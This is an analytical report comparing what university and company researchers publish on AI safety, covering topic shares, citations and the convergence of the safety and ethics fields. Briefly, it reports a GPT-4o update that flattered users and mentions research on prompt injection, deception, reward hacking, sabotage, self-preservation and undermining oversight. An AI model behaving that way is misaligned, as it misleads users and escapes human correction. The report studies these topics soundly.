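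At the least, these companies did not neglect safety compared with leading universities. Ahmed and colleagues reported a less favourable result for companies, but they studied responsible AI research across a much wider range of firms.

### What each sector studies

The eight categories only partly match the six subjects in the common summary:

| Category | What it includes | Subjects from the summary |
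| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks, audits, and whether a model copes with minor changes | Part of robustness |
| Alignment | Making systems functional, helpful and harmless; deception, power-seeking and reward hacking | RLHF and scalable oversight |
| Privacy and security | Privacy violations, hostile inputs, poisoned training data, theft of a model | Privacy and part of robustness |
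| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining a model's behaviour and decisions | Interpretability, including explainability |
| Ethics and bias | Biases in data and training; harm to marginalised groups | Fairness |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Addictiveness, persuasion, flattery of users, commercial misuse | None |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and corporate transparency | None |
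| Multi-agent and agentic safety | AI agents that act alone or with each other | None |

Strauss and colleagues show the number of papers in each category only in charts. One chart has a bar for each institution, divided into blocks by category, with a number on each block that represents at least ten papers. Only 27 of the 88 combinations of eleven institutions and eight categories have a number. These numbers add up to 524 of the 693 fractionally counted safety papers, so about a quarter are in blocks too small to label.

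A second chart divides the companies' papers into 2020–2022 and 2023–2025 but prints no counts. The study includes no breakdown by category for single years, but it gives a GitHub address for its code and data, which other researchers could use to make one.

#### Alignment and testing at companies

Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and Strauss and colleagues report that companies published much more on both after 2022. The alignment finding fits the common summary. But as in the 2024 company count, alignment is a single category, so the share of work on scalable oversight is unknown, and some of the papers may be mainly about improving products.

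Testing may be the largest category of company safety research, although it is not one of the six subjects. The second chart seems to list the categories by size, with testing first, followed by alignment, privacy and security, interpretability, and ethics and bias. If so, interpretability ranked fourth. In the 2024 company count, which excluded Microsoft, it ranked second, mostly because of Anthropic.

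Interpretability's low rank among companies does not show that they neglect it relative to universities, where it might rank even lower. Strauss and colleagues do not report whether the sectors differ on interpretability, and their category combines explainability with mechanistic interpretability, though companies may focus more on one and universities more on the other. The study also does not show clearly whether the sectors differ on robustness, because it counts papers on minor changes to inputs under testing and papers on hostile inputs under privacy and security.

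#### Bias at universities, privacy at Google

Universities gave much more prominence to ethics and bias than companies did, which fits the common summary. Much of the older fairness research dealt with hiring, lending and criminal justice systems that were not language models. The generative AI filter leaves out most of that research, and universities still have a clear lead, which makes the result more convincing. The category also includes research on other ethical questions, so the lead on fairness alone could be smaller or larger.

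The summary is less accurate on privacy, which is hard to call an academic subject when it is prominent at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues note that the company's research on privacy and security stands out by number of papers. Their data combine Google and DeepMind papers under the name "Google DeepMind", which accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers.

It is less clear how much of this research deals with privacy. A paper on training a language model without memorizing personal data would fall in the same category as one on stopping a hidden instruction on a web page from taking control of an assistant, but only the first is about privacy. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies and universities gave privacy about equal attention within responsible AI research before 2023. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that large technology companies,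 at least, do not leave privacy research to universities.

### The decline in bias research at companies

Strauss and colleagues write that companies' attention to model bias has waned and that research on ethics and bias now receives attention only from academics. That would be a change from the period from 2010 to 2022, when algorithmic fairness made up a larger share of companies' responsible AI papers than of universities', according to Ahmed and colleagues.

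The evidence for a decline is the second chart, which compares a 36-month period with a later one of 27 months. A company that published on bias at a steady rate would therefore appear to publish a quarter less in the later period.

Recent papers may also be missing from the data. Strauss and colleagues found fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023 at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They suggest that companies may be publishing less to protect their lead, but this would not explain the fall at the three universities. New papers take time to reach a database, which also affects ETO's figures, and this delay could explain part of the fall in both sectors.

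But these problems affect every category, and the companies' papers on alignment and testing still increased. Bias research therefore probably shrank as a share of the companies' safety papers, even if the number of bias papers fell by less than the chart suggests.

The companies published 255 safety papers across eight categories in just over five years, an average of about six per category per year. With so few papers, a change from eight one year to four the next could easily be chance. Combining the years into two periods raises the average to about 16 papers per category per period, but even then a drop from 18 to 13 would mean little.

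Part of the decline could also come from how the language model labelled the papers. It assigned each paper only one category, so a company paper that measures how a chatbot's answers vary with the user's race could be labelled as testing instead of bias. If companies increasingly treated bias as part of pre-release testing, the bias category would shrink even if bias research continued.

There is some evidence of such a shift. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies now treat bias as part of a model's personality, which they study before release along with its values. A paper on the values a model expresses might well be classified under alignment.

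The labels also did not always follow the definitions. The definition of post-deployment risks includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, but the language model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them relatively well cited, under alignment or other categories. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted these papers again in a separate keyword search, but did not do the same for bias.

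The claim that only academics now pay attention to bias is too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, Strauss and colleagues say only that the subject is far more prominent in academic research. In the chart of company papers, ethics and bias seems to rank fifth of eight by number of papers and third by citations. This evidence supports at most a moderate decline in the subject's share of company research.

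### Papers and citations

Universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as companies, but the companies' papers received many more citations. Strauss and colleagues give these fractional counts, for all of generative AI and not only for safety:

| Institution | Sector | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Corporate | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
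| Meta | Corporate | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | Corporate | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | Corporate | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| University of Washington | Academic | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
| Stanford | Academic | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| UC Berkeley | Academic | 23 | 421 | 9,705 |
| MIT | Academic | 20 | 607 | 12,276 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Academic | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
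| NYU | Academic | 17 | 411 | 7,136 |
| **All five companies** | Corporate | **78** | **1,527** | **119,845** |
| **All six universities** | Academic | **22** | **3,578** | **78,858** |

The companies' citation advantage varies widely among them. Google DeepMind has more citations than the four most cited universities combined, but Microsoft has about as many citations per paper as the University of Washington.

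In safety research too, whether companies dominate depends on the measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any university, mainly because of their papers on alignment and testing, but only Google DeepMind has published more safety papers than any university.

A few famous papers can also greatly affect citation totals. The dataset omits Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT and contains only an earlier announcement with no citation count. Strauss and colleagues report about 13,000 citations for the paper. Adding those citations would raise OpenAI's total by 73% and the average for all company papers from 78 to 87.

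#### The most cited 1%

Companies might get more citations simply because they work on popular subjects. To test this, Strauss and colleagues used a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome was whether a paper is among the most cited 1%. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the model is

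log(odds of being in the top 1%) = constant + effect of subject + effect of sector + effect of the two in combination

The subject is one of the eight safety categories or, for most papers, none. The last term allows the companies' advantage to vary by subject.

The paper reports that the probability of being in the top 1% is below 1–2% for academic papers and around 9% for company papers, and calls this a 4.5-fold increase in the odds. A rise from 2% to 9% is a 4.5-fold increase in probability but a 4.8-fold increase in odds. If the academic probability is 1%, both increases are at least ninefold.

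The regression is less informative than it sounds. It has a separate term for every combination of subject and sector, so its estimates are just the percentage of papers in each combination that reached the top 1%. The top 1% of 9,439 papers is about 94 papers, divided among 18 combinations of nine subjects and two sectors. The companies have an average of 48 safety papers per category, counted whole, and 9% of 48 is about four papers. One or two more papers in the top 1% would change the estimate considerably, and Strauss and colleagues report no margin of error.

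The regression also doesn't adjust for a paper's age, although papers from 2020 had about five years longer to collect citations than papers from March 2025. Google DeepMind's output fell especially steeply in 2024, so the companies' papers may be older on average. This could explain some of their citation advantage, though probably not all of a gap this large. However, the InstructGPT paper is missing from the data, which reduces the companies' advantage.

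The regression makes it less likely that the companies' lead in citations is due only to the subjects they study. It cannot show whether their papers are cited more because the work is better or because the companies are famous. Strauss and colleagues also point out that citations do not measure originality, since universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later apply.

### Research on deployed systems

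Strauss and colleagues are mainly concerned with how AI systems behave once people are using them. A model in a product works with search tools, content filters and instructions from the company that built the product, so it may behave differently than it did when researchers tested it alone. Other companies can also build products on the same model without the safeguards in the developer's own chatbot.

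*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In spring 2025, users complained that an updated version of the model agreed with nearly everything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluations specifically for sycophancy, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

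To measure the gap, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with high-risk uses and harms. For example, "hospital" and "clinician" identified medical papers, and "hallucinations" identified papers on accuracy. The shares here are fractions of each sector's generative AI papers:

| Area | Academic papers | Academic share | Corporate papers | Corporate share | Portion classed as safety, both sectors |
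| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% | 55% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% | 28% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% | 85% |
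| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% | 94% |

Altogether, Strauss and colleagues count 217 academic papers (6% of academic output) and 67 corporate papers (4% of corporate output). They conclude that both sectors neglect these areas and that companies neglect them more.

The difference between the sectors comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. In the other five areas combined, companies have a slightly larger share than universities, about 2.9% compared with 2.2%. On accuracy, the companies' share is twice the universities'. Universities also have an advantage in medicine, since several of the six have medical schools.

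In the first version of the paper, an April 2025 working paper, Strauss and colleagues mistakenly wrote that many of these areas were especially underrepresented in academic research. The later version says corporate research, which matches the numbers.

#### What the 4% refers to

The AI Disclosures Project reported that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before a product reaches the market, but it calculated that share from all 1,527 company papers on generative AI rather than from the 255 safety papers. The larger total includes papers on translation, coding and image generation. The remaining 4% is 67 papers, many of which are not safety papers.

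The table allows a rough estimate of the correct figure. If company papers in each area were as likely to count as safety research as all papers in that area, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers (12%) would deal with these areas, or slightly fewer if some papers fall into two areas. The same calculation for universities gives about 82 of 438, or 19%. The universities' share is still higher, but the companies' share is about three times the figure in the summary.

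The search also selects papers by the words in their abstracts, whether or not they study deployed systems. A laboratory test of whether a model can answer exam questions about hospital care would count, even if no hospital used the model. The search would miss a study of real conversations between users and a chatbot if the abstract contained none of the chosen words.

The same problem affects the statement that no paper in the sample covers addiction or relationships with chatbots. The search for behavioural risks included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", but no term for companionship, attachment or loneliness. It could easily have missed a paper on people who fall in love with a chatbot.

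For a more direct estimate, Strauss and colleagues used two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, to identify which papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems in use, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, with little difference between companies and universities. These figures are very rough because both models left many papers unclassified. They suggest that researchers in both sectors mostly test models before release, with no sign that companies do so more than universities.

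Some gaps do look real. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use filters widely in their products. Judging by their titles, two of the four are about moderating adverts on Google. The companies also published few papers on AI agents, even as agents were becoming popular products.

Companies have published some research on real use. Microsoft described what it learned from red-teaming 100 generative AI products, and Anthropic published Clio, a tool that analyses conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy. Clio covers only users of Anthropic's own app, not the customers of businesses that build on Claude. Companies also monitor their products and change their models in response to user reports, but much of this work never appears in a paper. The study therefore measures a gap in public research, which may be larger than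 the gap in what companies know.

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give outsiders access to records of how high-risk systems behave in use. These would include privacy-protected logs of events, traces of how a system arrived at its outputs, and details of each version of the model. Verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Legal protection would encourage companies and researchers to take part. Without such access, outside researchers have to rely mostly on public tests of the models, press reports of incidents, and the few collections of chat logs available to them.

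## Safety publications in 2025 and 2026

Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025, so they can't show whether universities and companies have since moved closer together in what they study. One way to measure this is to add up the differences between the two sectors' topic shares:

distance = ½ × sum over all subjects of |academic topic share − industry topic share|

The distance is 0% if both sectors have the same share of papers on each subject, and 100% if they share no subjects. Suppose universities' safety papers are 30% fairness, 10% interpretability, 20% alignment and 40% other subjects, while companies' are 10% fairness, 25% interpretability, 35% alignment and 30% other subjects. The distance is 30%, because 30% of one sector's papers would have to change subject to match the other's. The sectors are converging if the distance falls over time.

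Comparing the topic shares of academic and industry safety papers for 2026 would require a dataset that runs through that year and labels papers by both sector and subject. Three recent studies include later papers than Strauss and colleagues' data, but none compares topic shares by sector. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares AI safety papers with papers on AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examine who co-writes papers with whom in the same two fields. Arb Research, a research consultancy, lists a year of technical safety work in its 2025 "shallow review".

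| Dataset | Latest papers | Separates sectors | Separates safety subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Delaney and colleagues | July 2024 | Companies only | Yes |
| Research Almanac | 2024 | By organisation | No |
| Strauss and colleagues | March 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | 2025 | No | Yes |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2025, without two major conferences | No | Only safety and ethics |
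| Arb Research | November 2025 | In part | Yes |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | 2025 | Yes | No |

None of these datasets can show topic shares for 2026. The evidence for 2025 is indirect, but it suggests that safety and ethics papers have become more alike and that academics and company researchers both work on mechanistic interpretability. It doesn't show that topic shares in academia and industry have converged.

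### Subjects in ethics and safety papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who also wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, collected 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published at FAccT (942) and AIES (833) since both conferences began in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review and 35 other sources, mostly the websites of research groups.

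The stated collection date is 9 July 2025, but some of the examples from the ethics half appeared in the AIES proceedings of October 2025, so this half seems to extend a little past that date.

This dataset classifies papers as ethics based on where they were published. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared at AIES, so it counts as an ethics paper, although people associate its subject with safety. A fairness paper from a general machine learning conference would probably be in neither half. The comparison is therefore between two ethics conferences and a hand-picked set of safety papers, and it may exaggerate the difference between the fields.

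One of the researchers then read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and up to three of remedy. Nobody checked these labels independently. For the subjects in the common summary, the results look roughly like this:

| Subject | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | A central subject | Much less common |
| Privacy | Methods for protecting or deleting personal data | Much the same methods |
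| Robustness | Some recent work on jailbreaks, and on fairness when the data change | A central subject |
| Explainability | Explanations that affected people can understand and act on | Similar methods, often used to check that a decision is safe |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Rare | Common, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders |
| RLHF and related methods | Finding out what different groups of people value | Learning preferences from feedback or demonstrations |

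Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call some subjects exclusive to one field, but they seem to mean only that those subjects are much more common there. For example, they list machine unlearning among the methods found only in safety papers, but later describe it as a shared interest.

Safety and ethics researchers also share concerns about misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though they often ask different questions about them. If anyone can download a model's weights, for example, a safety researcher will probably ask who might misuse the model, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who is liable for the harm.

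### Similarity over time

To find out whether the fields were growing more alike, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a language model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measured the similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* with the formula

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. For each year, the researchers averaged the score over every pair of one ethics paper and one safety paper.

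The average rose over time, mostly because safety papers moved toward the typical ethics paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say the fields may be converging, but they also suggest that the rise could instead reflect more uniform prose, as researchers increasingly write with the same AI tools.

Both fields may also now be studying the same systems. In 2018, an ethics paper might have been about loan decisions and a safety paper about a robot arm. By 2025, both might have been about chatbots, one about stereotypes and the other about deception. Their abstracts would share many words even if the researchers were no more interested in each other's questions than before. The result is therefore weak evidence that the fields have converged in subject, and no evidence about sectors.

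### The 95.4% figure

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* reports that 95.4% of papers do not engage with the other field. To get this figure, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, which gives four groups:

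| | Low engagement | High engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low integration** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Radical confrontation: 32 papers |
| **High integration** | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

The total is 3,536 because 19 papers had no full text online.

About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers refer to it only in passing, and these also count as disengaged.

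Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields. The scores can't distinguish such a refusal from a narrow focus. Most research papers are about one narrow problem, and researchers training an image classifier with mislabelled photographs have little reason to discuss the ethics literature. It would help to know how many fairness papers engage with research on privacy, for example, since both belong to AI ethics. If that figure were also about 5%, the gap between safety and ethics would look quite ordinary.

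The scoring is also imprecise. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model beyond chance was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

Only 100 of the checked papers were randomly sampled from those the model had called disengaged. Even if the model labeled all 100 correctly, it could have mislabeled about 3% of the rest, or roughly 100 papers. That would lower the 95.4% to about 92.5%, so the broad conclusion would still hold.

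The fields engage with each other most directly on what values an AI system should have. Reward modelling, a part of RLHF, comes up in 25% of critical bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Some of these researchers use it to build in a wider range of values, while others doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. By contrast, about 20% of disengaged papers propose ways to make models more robust, but none of the 91 papers with high engagement do.

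### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including general machine learning and language conferences as well as FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

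Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1, one with only ethics keywords scores 0, and any paper in between is mixed. In this study, "mixed" refers to a paper's subject, not to company involvement.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
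| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. They describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The analysis included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

That description can't be right. By these definitions, a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can't have written a paper together, because it would count toward both of their records and at least one of them would no longer be a single-field author. Every collaboration between the two fields must therefore include someone with a mixed record.

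The published percentages suggest what happened. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and 68.2% for ethics. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Then

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The three figures are exactly consistent if there are only two groups of authors. So Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each author who publishes on both subjects to one group, perhaps the one that matches more of the author's keywords. Many of the collaborations within a field would then involve such authors.

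The separation is still real, because if two groups of about this size paired at random, only about half of the collaborations would be within a field. Roytburg and Miller also tested the result and found it very unlikely to be chance. But they found that people mostly collaborate with others who have a similar emphasis, which is a much milder claim than a split between two sets of specialists.

Their claim that a few people connect the fields is weaker. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers passed through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, and 88.1% passed through the top 5%. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the table is about authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few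 people having very many co-authors, as in many research fields.

The share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five steps is a better sign of the distance between safety and ethics research. It was 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller combined all six years for these results, so they don't show whether collaboration became more or less common. Their yearly count of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and then fell to 1,275 in 2025, but the 2025 data lack NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

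The results also depend on a broad definition of safety. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition would make the safety side of this network much smaller, and the amount of collaboration between the two sides could be quite different.

### Why a divide between fields is not a divide between sectors

Ethics and safety both have researchers in universities and companies, and neither study reports its results by affiliation. The results for ethics and safety therefore can't be treated as results for universities and companies, respectively.

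Universities and companies can have identical topic shares even if safety and ethics researchers never write together. For example, universities might publish 900 papers and companies 100, with half of each sector's papers on safety and half on ethics. Topic shares could also differ between the sectors while safety and ethics researchers wrote together all the time, if companies published mostly on alignment and universities mostly on fairness.

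Safety and ethics papers both come from a mix of sectors. Of the 35 sources that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used to extend the safety half, five are companies or their research divisions (Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research, Meta and OpenAI). The others include university groups in Berkeley, Princeton and Beijing, many nonprofits, and the British government's AI Security Institute. On the ethics side, at least a fifth of the conference papers in Ahmed and colleagues' data had a company author. Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind as affiliations, so the study of the divide also spans academia and industry.

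Of the three subjects that people usually associate with universities, fairness belongs mainly to the field of AI ethics, robustness mainly to AI safety, and privacy to both.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they point to separate conferences, funding and academic departments. This is plausible, but they measured only the conferences, and they don't report how much collaboration each conference had. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher may not collaborate because they work for different kinds of organisation, work in different departments of the same university, or have no problem in common.

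Both pairs of researchers have published their data, so others could use the authors' affiliations to distinguish between these explanations. They could also calculate how much of the growing similarity between the fields comes from company papers. If only the companies' safety papers had moved toward the typical ethics paper, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence between sectors than the current average is.

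### What companies worked on in 2025

Arb Research's review gives more detail about individual companies. It covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 and is limited to technical work on preventing future AI systems from having large unintended effects, leaving out misuse and policy. It also has no heading for fairness or privacy, so it can't show whether companies had returned to either subject.

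The reviewers began with more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations and kept about 700. They call the review shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry. A reader who worked for one of the organisations covered complained that the review listed three of that organisation's outputs under titles that a language model seemed to have made up, although the links were correct. A few such errors have little effect on the broad pattern, but the counts are approximate.

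The review sorts outputs by research agenda. Adding up the agendas under its main headings gives these totals for all sectors together. An output can appear under more than one agenda:

| Subject | Listed outputs |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability | about 200 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | about 180 |
| Several AI systems or several groups of people | about 60 |
| Using AI systems to supervise or explain AI systems, including debate | 25 |
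| Control of models that may have harmful aims | 22 |
| Adjusting a model's behaviour during training ("iterative alignment") | 18 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 |

The fourth row, the closest match to scalable oversight, has about one-eighth as many outputs as interpretability. Only six outputs are about debate. Scalable oversight was therefore a small subject in 2025, even within a narrow definition of safety research.

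Some subjects grew quickly. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that described its work as controlling untrusted AIs. A year later, Arb Research's review listed 22 outputs on control. Control researchers typically assume that a capable model may be trying to sabotage its task, and design checks to catch the sabotage. Research on several AI systems working together was also missing from the company papers that Delaney and colleagues reviewed. Arb Research's broader search, which included forum posts and authors from every sector, could partly explain both changes.

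The row on iterative alignment includes RLHF and similar training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on this in some sense, mostly in the teams that prepare companies' models for release. If that is right, about 28 people worked on it for each listed output. RLHF would look like a minor subject in companies if measured by publications, but more people probably work on it than on any other subject in the table.

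#### Company researchers and academics

Under the companies' own headings, the review lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. These 54 are probably far from all the company research, because people named under the companies also appear under the research agendas:

- Chris Olah of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI appear under reverse-engineering models.
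- Sam Marks of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appear under detecting lies and deception.
- Gao also appears under monitoring written reasoning, along with Rohin Shah and Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind.

The names listed for making reinforcement learning safer in general include several academics but none of the people listed under the companies. This comparison is a rough guide at best, because the review gives only some names for each agenda. It fits the view that companies favour interpretability, but it also shows them working on new kinds of monitoring that the common summary leaves out. OpenAI's safety teams in 2025 included one each for interpretability, robustness and safety oversight.

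Companies' interpretability research included Anthropic's work on circuit tracing. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly digest of papers, two Anthropic papers from March 2025 introduced and applied this method of reconstructing the steps a model takes to produce an output. While a dictionary of features shows which concepts are active, circuit tracing tries to show how one leads to the next. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might first identify Texas and then use that to find Austin, or it might have memorised the whole answer. The output would be the same either way, so only examining the steps could distinguish the two.

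Academics also work on this subject, including David Bau of Northeastern University and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, who are both listed under reverse engineering. The review doesn't show that university and company research are converging, because it has no figures on whether the subject's share of university papers has grown faster than its share of company papers.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in early summer 2025, each using its own internal tests. Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The researchers ran these tests in simulated settings and switched off some of the models' usual external safeguards.

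Anthropic released its findings on a research blog, so a search limited to peer-reviewed papers would miss them. If companies increasingly publish this way, counts of conference papers will make their safety research appear to shrink or change subject even if only the venue has changed.

Academic and industry researchers write some alignment papers together. A position paper on "positive alignment", or how AI systems could help people live good lives, has authors from Oxford, Stanford and several other universities as well as from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also combines a technical goal from safety research with a question about values that ethics researchers often ask. One paper can't establish a trend, but counting similar papers could help show whether there is one.

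### A possible break in arXiv's figures

Paper counts from arXiv that extend into 2026 may change for reasons unrelated to what researchers study. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that it would take review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Language models had made such papers quick to write, and arXiv was receiving more than its volunteer moderators could handle.

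A drop in the number of reviews could alter topic shares because some subjects have more reviews than others. Suppose universities post 1,000 safety papers in a year, including 200 reviews. Of the 1,000 papers, 250 are about fairness, and 100 of those are reviews. If no reviews appeared the next year and everything else stayed the same, fairness would fall from 25% of the papers (250 of 1,000) to 19% (150 of 800). Universities would seem to have lost interest in fairness, although they had done just as much new research on it.

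The comparison between sectors would also change if academics write more reviews than company researchers do. The effect would probably be smaller than in the example, because many reviews will still reach arXiv after a journal or conference accepts them. They will arrive months later, so the new practice could affect the figures for early 2026 most. Maganur and Kejriwal's data include only two months under the practice, and it does not affect Roytburg and Miller's conference papers. Anyone comparing arXiv papers from 2024 and 2026 could avoid the problem by removing reviews and position papers from both years.

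## Why universities and companies choose different subjects

Companies have published a great deal on RLHF, and Anthropic in particular on mechanistic interpretability, while universities focus more on bias and other ethical questions. Several factors may explain the difference. Companies own the largest models, have to satisfy customers and regulators, and employ many people who worry about catastrophic risks. They also keep some of their work private. Academics need publications and grants. All of these factors could be at work at once, but each would produce a somewhat different pattern of papers.

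### Models, computing power and data

Few universities could afford to train a leading model. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) puts the cost of training GPT-3 at tens of millions of dollars. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to all non-defence academic AI research, and according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, 90% of notable AI models came from industry.

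Companies also have data that nobody else can see. Strauss and colleagues list user conversations, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data, and internal test results. Academics who work with a company often need its approval to publish.

If access to resources were the main cause, companies would lead on subjects that require large models, paid labellers or user data. RLHF for language models fits this pattern well, since OpenAI needed GPT-3 and paid contractors to make InstructGPT. But the 2017 RLHF experiments with simulated robots took only a few hours of human labelling, so a university could have run smaller studies.

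Access to models explains companies' work on interpretability less well. Delaney and colleagues suggest that academia may be particularly suited to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models and the results make good papers. Access matters more for showing that a technique works on a commercial product. Outsiders could not have trained a dictionary on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic did not release the model's weights. Access could therefore explain why companies produced some of the best-known demonstrations, but not why a company would devote so many of its papers to the subject.

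It also doesn't explain why companies leaned toward adversarial examples before 2020, since researchers could study these on fairly small image classifiers. Timing may be part of the reason. Färber and Tampakis describe a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 papers from three machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Hagendorff and Meding tested fashionable terms, including "adversarial", and found that academic papers adopted them roughly two years later than company papers.

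When academics take up a new subject later than companies, the two sectors can look different even if they end up studying the same things. Suppose a subject's share of company papers grows by half each year, and its share of academic papers follows the same path two years later. When the subject reaches 9% of company papers, it will make up only 4% of academic ones.

The access explanation is weakest for research into deployed systems. In the comparison of eleven institutions, universities devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to high-risk uses and harms than companies did, even though only companies have full records of how people use their chatbots. The companies published little from these records, which suggests that access matters less here than what a company stands to gain or lose by publishing.

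### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues examined three reasons a company might have to work on a safety subject. The work might improve its reputation with customers and potential employees, help it comply with current or expected regulations, or make its products more useful. Their analysis gives very different results for RLHF and for multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with each other:

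| Incentive | RLHF | Multi-agent safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | Chatbots offend users less often | When several systems fail together, the public may not know which company to blame |
| Regulation | Chatbots produce less content that the law may prohibit, such as hate speech | Unclear responsibility makes effective rules hard to write |
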